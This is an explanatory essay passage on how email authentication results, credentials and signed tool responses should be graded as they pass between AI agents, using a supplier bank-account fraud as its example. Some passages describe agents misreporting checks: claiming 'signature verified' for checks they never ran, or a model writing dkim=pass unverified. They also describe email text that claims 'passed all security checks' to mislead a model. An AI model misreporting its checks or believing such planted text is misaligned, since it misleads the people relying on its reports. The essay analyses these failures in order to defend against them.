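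RFC 8601 requires a receiving server to remove any Authentication-Results header that carries its own organisation's name but arrived from outside. The inbox agent can then rely on a header with the company's name, because only the company's servers could have added it. Headers that name other organisations may remain, but the agent cannot tell whether they are genuine.

Agents need a broader version of this rule. A language model may read the headers and body as one text, so a sentence in the body such as "this message has passed all security checks" could mislead it just as a forged header would. It is safer for ordinary software to read the results from the company's own header and give them to the agent in a separate field that the email's author cannot write to.

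### One message through a mailing list

Suppose the supplier really does change banks, and its finance director announces the new account to customers through a trade association's mailing list. The email leaves supplier.example with a valid signature. The association's server, at list.example, receives it, and all three checks pass. The server then adds an unsubscribe footer and sends a copy to every subscriber, including the company.

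The company's server now receives a connection from list.example. If the mailing list kept the supplier's return address, SPF fails, because the association's machine isn't on the supplier's list of permitted servers. The supplier can't realistically list every forwarding system. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) notes that these systems are countless, changing and outside the sender's control. Mailing lists commonly substitute their own return address so that failed deliveries come back to them. SPF then passes for list.example, but that domain doesn't match the supplier's From address, so the pass doesn't count towards DMARC.

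The footer also breaks DKIM. It changes the body and therefore the hash, so the supplier's signature no longer verifies. Neither SPF nor DKIM now gives a matching pass, so DMARC fails. If the supplier asks recipients to reject such mail, the company may refuse the announcement even though the supplier's director sent it.

Nobody acted dishonestly, and dkim=fail is correct, since the text did change. But the company would get the same result if someone at the association had replaced the account number.

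Some lists avoid the failure by putting their own address in the From field and signing the message themselves. DMARC then passes because the From field now names the list. The new address is accurate, but it gives the company no evidence that the supplier wrote the announcement.

### The Authenticated Received Chain

Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, published as RFC 8617, offer a different repair. Each relay records the results it obtained on arrival, before it changed anything, and signs the record. A re-signed telephone call can lose the grade it started with, whereas ARC carries the earlier results along with the newer ones. A server that takes part adds a set of three headers:

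- ARC-Authentication-Results contains the results of the server's checks when the message arrived.
- ARC-Message-Signature is a signature over the body and selected headers as the message leaves, including any changes the server made.
- ARC-Seal is a signature over all the ARC headers so far, from the first set to the new one. It does not cover the body.

The headers in a set share an instance number, which starts at i=1 and rises by one with each new set, so a recipient can see the order in which the servers added the sets. A message can carry at most 50 sets, which limits the work of validation, since each set can require two DNS queries.

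The seal also contains a chain validation value, cv. It is "none" if the message arrived without a chain, "pass" if the server validated the chain, and "fail" if validation failed. A failure is permanent. The server that finds a broken chain seals only its own set, later servers add nothing, and the recipient must treat the message as if it had no chain. ARC has no value for a temporary error, so even a DNS outage during validation counts as "fail", and a genuine message can lose its recorded history because of a fault that lasted a minute. Authentication-Results avoids this confusion by using separate values for temporary errors and failures.

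### A chain with two servers

Let the director's announcement pass through one more relay. The company pays a scanning service, scanner.example, to receive its mail first and replace suspicious web links with safe ones. Both the list and the scanner use ARC. The list adds the first set (the dots stand for long strings of characters):

```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; mx.list.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=supplier.example;
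  dkim=pass header.d=supplier.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=supplier.example
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=list.example; bh=...; b=...
ARC-Seal: i=1; d=list.example; cv=none; b=...
```

The scanner receives the version with the footer, obtains its own results, replaces a link and adds another set:

```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=2; mx.scanner.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=list.example;
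  dkim=fail header.d=supplier.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=supplier.example; arc=pass
ARC-Message-Signature: i=2; d=scanner.example; bh=...; b=...
ARC-Seal: i=2; d=scanner.example; cv=pass; b=...
```

The company's server then validates the chain:

1. It collects the sets, finds two, and sees that the newest does not report "fail".
2. It checks the structure. Each set must have one header of each kind, the numbers must run from 1 without gaps, and cv must be "none" in the first set and "pass" in every later one.
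3. It verifies the newest message signature, the scanner's, against the text that arrived. This passes, because nobody has changed the message since.
4. It may also try the older message signature. The list's no longer verifies, because the scanner replaced a link. This does not invalidate the chain, and it shows that the message changed after it left the list.
5. It verifies the scanner's seal and then the list's. Both pass, so the chain is valid.

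The supplier's signature still fails when the company checks it directly, but the company learns from the chain that list.example reported a valid signature from the supplier before adding the footer.

According to Andersen and colleagues, a valid chain is evidence that the domain in the newest seal sent the message with this body, that it determined the recorded results when the message arrived, and that the earlier chain was already on the message at that point. They compare a recorded result to testimony, because no later server can repeat the check. The company never received the text that the supplier signed, which had no footer.

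### Deciding whether to trust the recording server

Under the protocol, a chain can be valid even if the results recorded in it are false. Suppose the fraudster sets up a server at relay.example, writes an email with the supplier's address in the From field, and adds a first set that reports dkim=pass for supplier.example. His seal verifies because he made it with his own key. The company can establish that relay.example recorded the pass, but that is no reason to believe the email passed the check.

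A dishonest relay can also misuse another server's honest result. It could take the ARC set that list.example added to the director's genuine announcement, attach it to a text with a different account number, and add a valid second set of its own. The list's seal would still verify because it doesn't cover the body. The list's message signature would fail, but it also failed when the scanner replaced a link, and the protocol allows this. To rely on the list's dkim=pass, the company has to trust that the list checked properly and also trust every later server that could have changed the text. The company may have good reason to trust the scanner, since it hired it, but it needs some other evidence to trust the list.

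If the company accepts the announcement, the DMARC result remains "fail". *ARC is being retired* (2026), a guide from Suped, which sells DMARC monitoring, notes that a receiver which departs from a domain's published policy must give a reason in its reports to the domain's owner. The payments agent could usefully do the same, recording "signature failed, accepted because we trust the list" and leaving the grade unchanged, so that an auditor could later question the decision.

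### What deployment taught

Adams and Levine want the IETF to end the ARC experiment and label the protocol "Historic". They report that ARC worked early on inside single organisations and tightly controlled data centres, where the operator already trusted every server. Between organisations without that existing trust, each receiver needed to know which signers to trust, but no internet-wide reputation system for signers succeeded in the experiment's ten years. Receivers instead relied on lists of relays whose results they always or mostly accepted, which gave attackers a reason to break into or imitate those relays. Each receiver also had to decide for itself how many relays to trust and how to reconcile conflicting results, so different companies could treat the same message differently.

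At the end of January 2026 Seth Blank, an editor of the original ARC specification, disputed that ARC had failed, saying he had seen evidence of strong adoption. A few days later, in the thread *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, he was more comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was ready. CaptainDNS, a vendor of email tools, summarizes the case for retirement as too little adoption and too little trust between domains. Blank's objection addresses only adoption. Even if many servers add and validate chains, a small company may have no basis for judging an unfamiliar signer.

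In late November 2026 ARC was still an experimental protocol, and the IETF had not approved its retirement. On 14 November Barry Leiba, who chairs the working group, proposed dropping the retirement draft and reconsidering retirement once ARC's intended successor, DKIM2, is finished. According to Suped, comments were open until 30 November. The headline of Touil (2026), *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished*, presents the hold as settled, but at that point it was only the chair's proposal.

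### How DKIM2 would record changes

Adams and Levine also fault ARC for identifying the relays that changed a message without recording what they changed. DKIM2 is meant to supply that record. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe a design in which a domain that handles a message hashes its current contents and signs the hash along with details of the transmission, including the source and destination. These details are a defence against replay, in which an attacker resends one validly signed message to thousands of people.

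Under the IETF draft of 1 November 2026, systems that alter the body or the headers also describe their changes. The association's server would record the footer it added. If that record is complete enough to undo the change, the company can remove the footer and check the supplier's signature on the director's original text. It no longer has to rely on the list's report that the signature passed earlier, and it can see that the list added a footer and did not change the account number.

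The record helps less when a relay has good reason to withhold what it removed. A scanner that deletes a malicious attachment is unlikely to forward it so that the recipient can restore it. The recipient must then trust the scanner, much as it does under ARC.

It is uncertain how much of this will come into use. *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026) proposes a reduced version that operators could install as a plug-in, without modifying their mail servers' core software. In this version, body recipes, which are the instructions for reconstructing a changed body, are optional. That would probably speed up adoption, but a recipient could again learn who had handled a message without learning how they had changed its text. Stalwart, which makes a mail server, has already implemented an earlier draft. *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* (Touil,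 2026) reports that the IETF is preparing to sign mail on its lists, starting with the one where engineers discuss DKIM. Mailing lists are a good place to test whether the records survive ordinary edits.

### A footer and a paraphrase

Like the mailing list, the summarising agent changes the text in good faith and breaks the link to any signature on the original. Agents could borrow ARC's main idea and record the results of checks made before the change. The inbox agent's sentence about the new bank account would then carry spf=softfail, dkim=none and dmarc=fail, and the payments agent would have a reason to stop. This should work fairly well inside one company, as ARC did.

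The comparison fails because a summary can't be undone the way an added footer can. A footer leaves every word of the director's announcement in place, so a short record of the change is enough to restore the original. Nobody can reconstruct an email from "Supplier's finance director approved new bank account", so a record that made this possible would have to include the email itself.

A signature on an email does not cover a summary of it, so any check result passed along with the summary needs a label such as "result for the original email; text since rewritten".

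More seriously, a paraphrase can change the claim, as happened when the summarising agent stated a reported approval as fact. A person or another model has to compare the meaning of the two texts to find such a change.

The digest also combines forty items from different emails. ARC allows one chain per message, so a chain attached to the whole digest could not show which results belong to which item. Each item needs its own record. Software should copy the results into that record, because a language model can write dkim=pass even when mail software has not run the check.

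## Verifiable credentials: passing on the source's own signed statement

In telephone and email authentication, the recipient relies on what a relay reports about a call or message. With a verifiable credential, the organisation that knows something signs a statement of it, the relays pass it on unchanged, and the recipient checks the signature itself. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, publishes a common format called the Verifiable Credentials Data Model. Version 2.0 became a finished standard in May 2025, along with six related specifications, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

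The payments agent could use a credential to establish whether the supplier's finance director has the authority to change the supplier's bank account, something no email check covers.

### The parts of a credential

Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model*, an entry in a catalogue of standards, describes a "triangle of trust" among issuers, holders and verifiers. The issuer makes and signs the statement, the holder keeps it and presents it when necessary, and the verifier checks it. The issuer and verifier need not be in contact at the time, but the verifier must decide beforehand which issuers to believe about which subjects. The data model leaves that decision to the verifier.

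Suppose the supplier issues its finance director a credential for one year. In simplified form it might contain:

```
issuer:             supplier.example
validFrom:          2026-03-01
validUntil:         2027-02-28
credentialSubject:  holder of key 7F3A...
                    role: finance director
                    authority: may change bank details
credentialStatus:   entry 4217 in the supplier's revocation list
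evidence:           passport seen in person; board resolution
                    of 24 February 2026
proof:              signature made with the supplier's key
```

The entries under credentialSubject are the claims, and the proof lets software detect any change to them. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* distinguishes embedded proofs, which sit inside the credential as this one does, from enveloping proofs, which wrap around it.

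The issuer can use the optional evidence property to describe what it checked, so it is the natural place to record the basis of a grade. A credential without it is still valid, but the verifier can't tell whether anyone checked, as with a missing P in Vectors of Trust.

### The director's credential in use

Before issuing the credential, the supplier's company secretary looks at the director's passport and the board resolution. The director's software generates a key pair, and the secretary puts an identifier for the director's public key into the credential. The director keeps the credential and her private key in a wallet, an application for storing them.

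In September she writes to the customer with a new account number, signs that instruction with her own key and attaches the credential. The inbox agent may summarise the message, but it also forwards the instruction and the credential without changing a character. The payments agent then calls ordinary software, which goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature on the credential against the supplier's public key, which the company obtained when it signed the supply contract. A key that arrived in the same email would prove nothing, because a fraudster could send his own.
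2. It checks that the date falls within the validity period.
3. It looks up entry 4217 in the supplier's revocation list.
4. It checks the signature on the instruction against the key named in the credential.
5. It compares the claims with the company's own rule on who may change a supplier's bank details.

The data model separates *verification*, which establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, from *validation*, in which the verifier decides whether the claims meet its needs. Neither implies that the claims are true.

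If the director resigns in October, the credential will still have a valid signature and will not expire for another four months, so the supplier must revoke it. Under W3C's status-list method, the issuer publishes a signed string of at least 131,072 bits, in which each credential has its own position. To revoke this credential, the issuer changes its bit from 0 to 1. Verifiers download the whole list, so the issuer does not learn which credential they are checking.

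A payments agent that uses yesterday's copy of the list can accept a credential that the supplier revoked this morning. If the agent can't reach the list, it should report "status unknown" rather than "valid" or "revoked", just as mail servers report a temporary error separately from a failure. The list shows only the present status, so if the director signs an instruction on Monday and resigns on Wednesday, an agent that processes it on Thursday needs a rule about which day's status counts. For a change of bank details, it would be sensible to refuse and ask the supplier, since a day's delay would do little harm.

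### Grading the issuer's check

A credential that passes every step gives the company good reason to believe that the supplier vouched for the holder of this key. How useful that is depends on how carefully the supplier checked the holder's identity, and public frameworks grade such checks.

The current guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, is SP 800-63-4 (2025). It has separate scales for identity proofing, authentication and the statements that one service sends another. The EU's rules on electronic identification use one scale of low, substantial and high. The two frameworks describe the check on a person's identity roughly as follows:

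| Step on the scale | NIST identity assurance level (IAL) | EU assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | IAL1: the provider validates basic details against credible sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant | low: the provider may assume that the applicant has recognised identity evidence and that it is genuine |
| middle | IAL2: the provider collects more evidence and applies stricter checks to the evidence and the applicant | substantial: the provider checks the evidence and takes steps against lost, stolen or expired documents |
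| highest | IAL3: a trained agent meets the applicant on site and collects a biometric, such as a facial image | high: the provider also compares the applicant's physical features with an authoritative source |

A grade in one row can't be converted into a grade in another. IAL2 covers only identity proofing, while an EU level also covers how the provider issues and manages the means of identification and how the person logs in with it, and a scheme has to meet the requirements for each part. A label can also change meaning between editions. NIST's 2017 edition required no identity proofing for IAL1, but the 2025 edition requires some, so a credential that states only "IAL1" is ambiguous. This is a good reason to follow the rule in Vectors of Trust that a grade must identify the document defining it.

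A strong signature does not improve a weak check. Suppose, for illustration, that an issuer gives 2 credentials in 100 to the wrong person, and that the chance of a forged signature passing is one in a billion. The chance that a valid credential names the wrong person is then about

0.02 + 0.000000001 ≈ 2 per cent

Better cryptography can reduce only the second number. Lingo Telecom's signatures on the fake Biden calls were also genuine, but the company had accepted inadequate proof before signing.

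Identity levels do not cover authority, so the credential in the example needs the passport as the basis for the director's identity and the board resolution as the basis for her authority. If the supplier reports a single level for both, the verifier can't tell which is weak.

### Agent cards and payment mandates

Developers have started to use signed statements to describe agents themselves. In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, an agent's provider publishes a card, a file listing the agent's name, provider, network address and skills. Since version 0.3, the provider can sign the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of the provider's key issued the card and that nobody has since altered the address to divert messages.

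A signed card would identify the inbox agent to the payments agent, but it would provide no information about any particular message. The skills listed on the card are the provider's own description, so an entry such as "verifies email signatures" is no evidence that the agent verified the signature on a particular message.

In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A cart mandate covers particular goods at a particular price. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away, and it can set conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. Because the user signs the terms, a merchant does not have to rely on an agent's report that the user agreed.

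A mandate from the paying company would show that its agent may settle the supplier's invoice, but not that the account number in the email belongs to the supplier. The closest equivalent for the account number is the director's signed instruction, in which her signature covers the number.

### Warrant certificates for tool responses

Agents also get much of their information from databases and web services, which seldom sign their answers in a form that an agent can pass on. Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, proposes that they should. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Bondar, its sole author, submitted it independently on 1 March 2026. It expired on 2 September, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Its detailed design is worth studying, but it is not a standard and the task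 force has not endorsed it.

Under the proposal, a root authority certifies authorities for particular fields, such as health or law. Each of these audits organisations in its field and certifies their data services. Software called a provenance layer stands between the agent and the services. When the agent sends a query, the service computes its answer and signs it:

signature = Sign(private key, H(query || response || timestamp || nonce || agent identity))

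H is a hash function, and the double bars join the items together. Including the query stops anyone from presenting the answer to one question as the answer to another. The nonce is a random number that the agent generates for each query, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. Including the agent's identity stops anyone from passing off an answer given to one agent as an answer to another. The service also writes each item's length before the item, so nobody can move characters from one item to the next without changing the hash.

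The provenance layer checks the signature and whether the service's certificate is still valid. It then delivers the answer with a warrant certificate, which bundles the signed record with the certificates that lead up to the root authority. If a check fails, the layer must keep the answer out of the agent's context.

It also keeps a log of the exact queries and responses. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, which is presumably why Bondar recommends publishing the latest hash in an outside log from time to time.

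The draft defines four Warrant Attestation Levels (WAL):

| Level | What the system does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | keeps no record of provenance | exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | logs each source and response, with signatures optional | general information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | accepts signed responses from certified sources and verifies them | business intelligence |
| WAL-3 | also sends every tool call through the provenance layer, keeps the hash-linked log and prevents agents from certifying their own output | medical decision support, legal research, financial trading |

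These levels grade a whole system, not a single answer. The payments agent would learn from "WAL-3" how its company handles tool calls, but not how far to believe one supplier.

### Certifying sources and not content

Bondar certifies where an answer came from and deliberately does not judge whether it is right. A system that judged content would have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, how to represent each claim, and how well each is supported. The argument is that with enough traffic this review becomes a formality, and people trust the label "certified" more than the review deserves. Each source is audited at registration and again at each renewal, and the cryptography adds less than a millisecond per query.

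The argument about cost is convincing. The argument about labels applies equally to warrant certificates, since a valid answer gets its source's full institutional standing in that source's field, whatever the answer contains. The draft opens with a trusted service whose answer derives from a retracted study. If that service is registered, its signature verifies and the answer arrives with the service's standing. The log would help someone find the error later, but the agent would already have acted. Bondar acknowledges that the design does not defend against inaccurate sources or sources that answer outside their field.

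The bank-account email is a harder case. The fraudster is not a registered source, so a strict WAL-3 system would block his email from reaching the inbox agent, along with every honest email from an unregistered sender. The company could register its own mail server instead. The server would then truthfully sign that it had received this text, and the fraudster's words would reach the agent with a valid certificate. The draft calls this semantic laundering, where weak information gains standing from the trusted channel that delivers it. Preventing it would require a certificate that distinguishes what a source vouches for from what it merely stores for other people.

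A similar problem arises when an agent writes to a registered database and later reads its own words back with a signature on them. Bondar used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a formal model, to test a rule that agents cannot write to or influence registered sources. The checker found this loop in three steps without the rule, and did not find it in the 286 states it explored with the rule. This supports the rule's logic in a small model, but companies would still have to enforce it in systems where agents routinely update records.

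One alternative the draft offers such companies is to give no standing to data when the agent that wrote it requests it. In the bank-account example, however, the inbox agent writes the note in the supplier database and a different agent, the payments agent, reads it. This remedy would therefore let the note through with a valid certificate, and a system could still qualify for WAL-3. Banning all agents from writing would stop the note, as would the draft's remaining alternative, in which an institution reviews what agents write before anyone can query it.

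The formula for standing also assigns zero to an answer whether its certificate is invalid or missing, while mail servers distinguish the two cases.

Signed statements work best when the source is the authority on the fact in question. For example, a company register records who the directors are, and a bank records whose name is on an account. A signed statement from the supplier's bank that the new account belongs to the supplier would help the payments agent more than any grade for the email.

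### Paraphrases, borrowed credentials and privacy

The director's signature does not cover the digest's summary of her instruction, so the payments agent can verify the instruction only if the digest includes the signed original or a reference for fetching it. Software should then take the account number from the signed text, and the digest only alerts the agent to that text. In Bondar's design, the log preserves the original answers for auditors, but the certificate does not protect an agent's later interpretation of them.

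A genuine credential can also accompany a false message. The director sends hers to many customers, and a fraudster who obtains a copy can attach it to his own email. The checks on the supplier's signature, the dates and the revocation status will all pass. Only the check on the instruction's signature will fail, because the fraudster does not have her private key. If an inbox agent skips this check and reports "credential verified", the report is accurate, but the payments agent will probably misread it.

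Wallets can respond to a fresh challenge from the verifier, which shows that the holder is taking part in this exchange and stops a fraudster from reusing an old response. But the response doesn't necessarily cover the text sent with it, so the director's signature has to include the account number.

Every relay that forwards a credential also receives the personal data in it. An issuer can limit this by recording "identity checked at IAL2" instead of a passport number. Some formats also allow selective disclosure, where the holder reveals only some of the claims. With SD-JWT, one of the formats in W3C's overview, the issuer hashes each claim together with a random value and signs the hashes. The director can then reveal her authority to change bank details while hiding her date of birth, and the signature still verifies. BBS, also in the overview, lets her software derive a new proof for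 each verifier, so two verifiers can't use the proofs to discover that they dealt with the same person.

This privacy leaves the verifier with less evidence for its grade. Logs can also undo the privacy. Bondar's log stores exact queries and responses, must never delete an entry, and should be copied to outside auditors, so any personal data in a tool's answer would stay there.

### If the signature scheme weakens

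All of these methods assume that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms or mention signatures, so their statement does not establish that any signature scheme is affected.

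Outsiders have tried to infer more from an advisory the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many signature schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Valsorda cites the methods the agency asks operators to look for, which include the signature schemes ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, but not RSA, an older scheme.

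Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure than Valsorda, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve, and the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in the news report *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays security writer Bruce Schneier's statement that a reliable source had called P-256 broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Valsorda's reading is plausible, but it rests on inference and one second-hand report.

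If it is correct, verifiable credentials are very vulnerable. Bondar requires every source to use either P-256 or Ed25519. W3C's overview lists signature suites based on ECDSA, EdDSA (which includes Ed25519) and BBS. BBS uses pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list, so the method with the best privacy may also need replacing. Telephone tokens use P-256 too, and most DKIM signatures use RSA.

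An attacker who could derive the supplier's private key could issue himself a director's credential, and it would pass every check in the example. Valsorda suggests that the official wording may mean an attack is possible but still too expensive for most organisations. In that case, an attacker would be more likely to start with a root authority's key than with one supplier's invoices, because holding that key would let him certify any source.

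Old records would also become less trustworthy, because once forgery is feasible, a signature alone can't show that a credential dated 2025 was not made in 2027. A hash of the credential published before the attack existed could still show this if the hash function remains sound.

The planned replacement for these signatures is ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect those standards. NIST (2026) remains confident in them and urges organisations to move to them faster. Anthropic had published separate results on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the attack they describe needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical.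 The group still recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems whose algorithms operators can replace quickly.

ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, which is another reason to carry them in a separate field and not in the text a model reads. Adding them is not enough, because, as Valsorda points out, authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable keys remain trusted. A payments agent that accepts either an ML-DSA or a P-256 credential could still accept a forged P-256 one.

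Agents can prepare by recording the algorithm and the date as part of a grade's basis, for example "credential signature verified, P-256, 5 December 2026". If researchers later confirm that P-256 is weak, the company can search for every payment that depended on it and check those suppliers again. If the record said only "signature verified", the company would have to recheck every supplier whose signature it had verified.

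## Rules for passing a grade from one agent to the next

Most of what agents tell one another is unsigned, and rewording a signed message breaks its link to the signature, so every relay has to decide what grade to give its own version. One rule settles most cases: a relay may raise a grade only if it makes a new check and names it. Otherwise it passes on the grade it received, or a lower one if its own work has made the claim less reliable.

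### Why relaying adds no evidence

An event is evidence for a claimed origin only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The summarising agent's job is to list everything in the mailbox, so it would have listed the bank-account email whoever wrote it. The email's appearance in the digest therefore doesn't change the odds about who sent it. All the summarising agent's other information about the sender came from the inbox agent's report, so unless it checks another source, it can't have better grounds than that report contains.

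The philosopher John Locke (1690) reached the same conclusion about historical testimony. He wrote in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", and criticized people who treat a doubtful statement as certain because many others have repeated it. He approved of how English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but never a copy of the copy, however credible the witnesses.

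The most questionable premise is that the relay would have passed the message on regardless. If a mail server deletes every email that fails DMARC, delivering one gives the recipient some evidence. But deleting failures is a check that the server can name ("passed our DMARC filter"), and the recipient can ask how good the filter is.

A new check raises only the grade it bears on. International bank account numbers include two check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, that expose most typing errors. If the summarising agent runs that calculation, it can report "check digits valid", which is good evidence that nobody accidentally swapped two digits. The fraudster's own account number would also pass, so the grade for the sender doesn't change.

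A relay that lowers a grade should also give its reason, for instance that it condensed a long text and may have lost a condition. Without a reason, the recipient can't tell whether the reduction is justified or is deflation.

### "I verified this" and "I heard it was verified"

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) call a report *testimony* if it comes from a source that directly established the fact, and *hearsay* if it passed through an intermediary that did not. They point out that "X told me" fits both. If the summarising agent writes "the inbox agent told me the signature is valid", the inbox agent may have checked the signature or may have just read the words "digitally signed" at the foot of the email.

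One message can also put an agent in different positions towards different facts. Suppose that a clerk at the supplier heard the director approve the account and sent a signed email about it, and that the inbox agent verified the signature:

| | The signature verified | The director approved the account |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | no knowledge | direct observation |
| Inbox agent | direct observation | testimony |
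| Summarising agent | testimony | hearsay |
| Payments agent | hearsay | hearsay |

Once the inbox agent has checked a signature, it can honestly write "signature verified", while the summarising agent can write "the inbox agent reports that it verified the signature". If the summarising agent shortens this to "signature verified", it claims a check it never ran, and a reader who sees both messages may think the signature was checked twice.

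US courts allow hearsay within hearsay only if every layer qualifies separately. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) cites this rule as a legal forerunner of grading a chain by its weakest link. The paper takes its own model from hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by grading each person who had passed them on.

Jiao and colleagues also link the type of evidence to the wording an agent may use. In their test, an agent may assert what it has observed or verified, must attribute a first-hand report to its source, must hedge a relayed or unverified report, and must label its own inferences as inferences. They present this only as a convention for their task, but it suits the bank-account message. The payments agent can honestly write, "an email reportedly says that the director approved the account". Language models often fail to keep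 such a sentence intact.

### Semantic laundering and self-licensing

Bondar's draft on warrant certificates takes the term "semantic laundering" from an earlier paper, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026). That paper defines the *warrant* of a claim as a pair, ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from the observations to the claim. A processing step counts as *epistemically relevant* only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. A validated rule is one whose correctness somebody has established externally, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

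Semantic laundering is defined as a claim with weak warrant crossing a boundary, such as a tool call, and gaining strong warrant without any relevant step. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a claim's warrant consists of its observations and rules, which haven't changed. The definition makes sense if "strong" refers to the status the system assigns to the claim, as in Bondar's later draft. On that reading, laundering violates the no-increase rule.

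For example, the payments agent might have a tool called "supplier expert", which is a second language model that receives only the digest line. It answers, "The director has approved this change; low risk." The surrounding software files the answer as a tool result, in the same form as a bank statement or a database record, and the payments agent treats it as a finding.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that many agent systems can't prevent this. Their theorem of inevitable self-licensing has three assumptions:

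- Agents and tools produce the same type of statement, and the system treats their outputs as interchangeable.
- The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- The system decides whether to assert a statement, assert it conditionally or refuse it, and statements generated by a language model can influence that decision.

The proof sketch then runs as follows:

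1. The agent's model generates a statement, p₁.
2. The agent passes p₁ to a tool that contains another language model, which returns p₂.
3. The system accepts p₂ as an observation, because it accepts every tool result as one.
4. The system uses p₂ to decide the status of p₁.
5. So a statement from the same kind of process that produced p₁ has helped to decide the status of p₁, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular justification.

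They conclude that a more capable model would not help, because the fault lies in how the system classifies outputs. They say the assumptions only describe the dominant design and are not logically necessary.

The final step proves less than the theorem's name suggests. Justification is circular only when the support for p₂ comes from p₁. That happens in the "supplier expert" example, but it need not happen if the second model reads the original email or the contract. Similarly, one accountant can audit another without circularity by checking the receipts, even though both are the same kind of source. The assumptions therefore allow self-licensing and leave the system with no way to detect it, which is a serious defect, but they don't show that every such review is circular.

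The assumption about tool results is the easiest to drop. Romanchuk and Bondar propose that developers sort tools into classes:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | reports the state of the outside world | sensor, database query | yes |
| Computation | transforms observations by a fixed procedure | sorting, filtering | yes |
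| Generator | produces new statements | language model | no |

Under these labels, the "supplier expert" is a generator, and its answer stays weak. Verifying a signature would be a computation on the email and the public key, so the system could accept the result.

The tool classes are too coarse in places. When the payments agent queries the supplier database, a note the inbox agent wrote there would count as an observation, because the sample code that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend gives strong warrant to any confirmed result from an observer. They say this code judges content instead of the channel, but it still decides by the kind of tool. Text-recognition software that reads scanned invoices is also hard to classify, since it may use a neural network and still mostly report what is on the page. It seems better to label each item by where it originated and to use the tool's class as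 one part of its basis.

### When a model's review counts as evidence

Under the same scheme, a generator's output always counts as weak, even if the model is ideal. That is a sensible default but too strict as a principle. Medical tests also make random errors, but doctors rely on them because someone has measured how often they are wrong. A model's review is evidence about a text to the extent that its verdict varies with whether the text is right.

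Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The best single reviewer found about 40 per cent of the errors. If a reviewer misses the other 60 per cent, then even if it never flags a correct passage, its silence can multiply the odds that a passage is correct by at most

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

A clean review by that model is therefore real but weak evidence. Newer models may well find more.

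Song also compared pairs of reviews. A fresh session of the model that had written the material found 56 of the 150 errors, and a model from another company found 64. Together they found 85, while two fresh sessions of the original model together found 64. The mixed pair may have done better because the other model was a better reviewer, not because it was different, since the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model. The mixed pair would have found about 96 errors if each model's chance of finding an error were independent of the other's, so different models still tend to miss the same errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking by a model from another family is often more useful than self-checking, and that mathematical and logical tasks benefit the most.

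In those tasks the reviewer can find the error in the text itself, but a false origin usually leaves no trace there. The digest line "Supplier's finance director approved new bank account" reads the same whether the director or a fraudster wrote the email behind it. A model that sees only this line must judge both cases the same way, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of who wrote the email, however capable the model is.

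If the reviewer also gets the full email and the supplier's past correspondence, it might notice an unfamiliar greeting or a changed reply address. Because this comparison uses new observations, the relay can record it as a new check, such as "compared with 12 earlier emails; no difference found". The check's weight depends on how often such comparisons catch forgeries, which somebody has to measure.

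The claim in Bondar's draft that interpretation can only lose observations and rules goes too far in the other direction. It is true of a relay that only rewords, but not of one that compares or calculates while it reads. The January paper's claim that a generative step does not *automatically* preserve warrant is more careful.

### Five relays at 90 per cent

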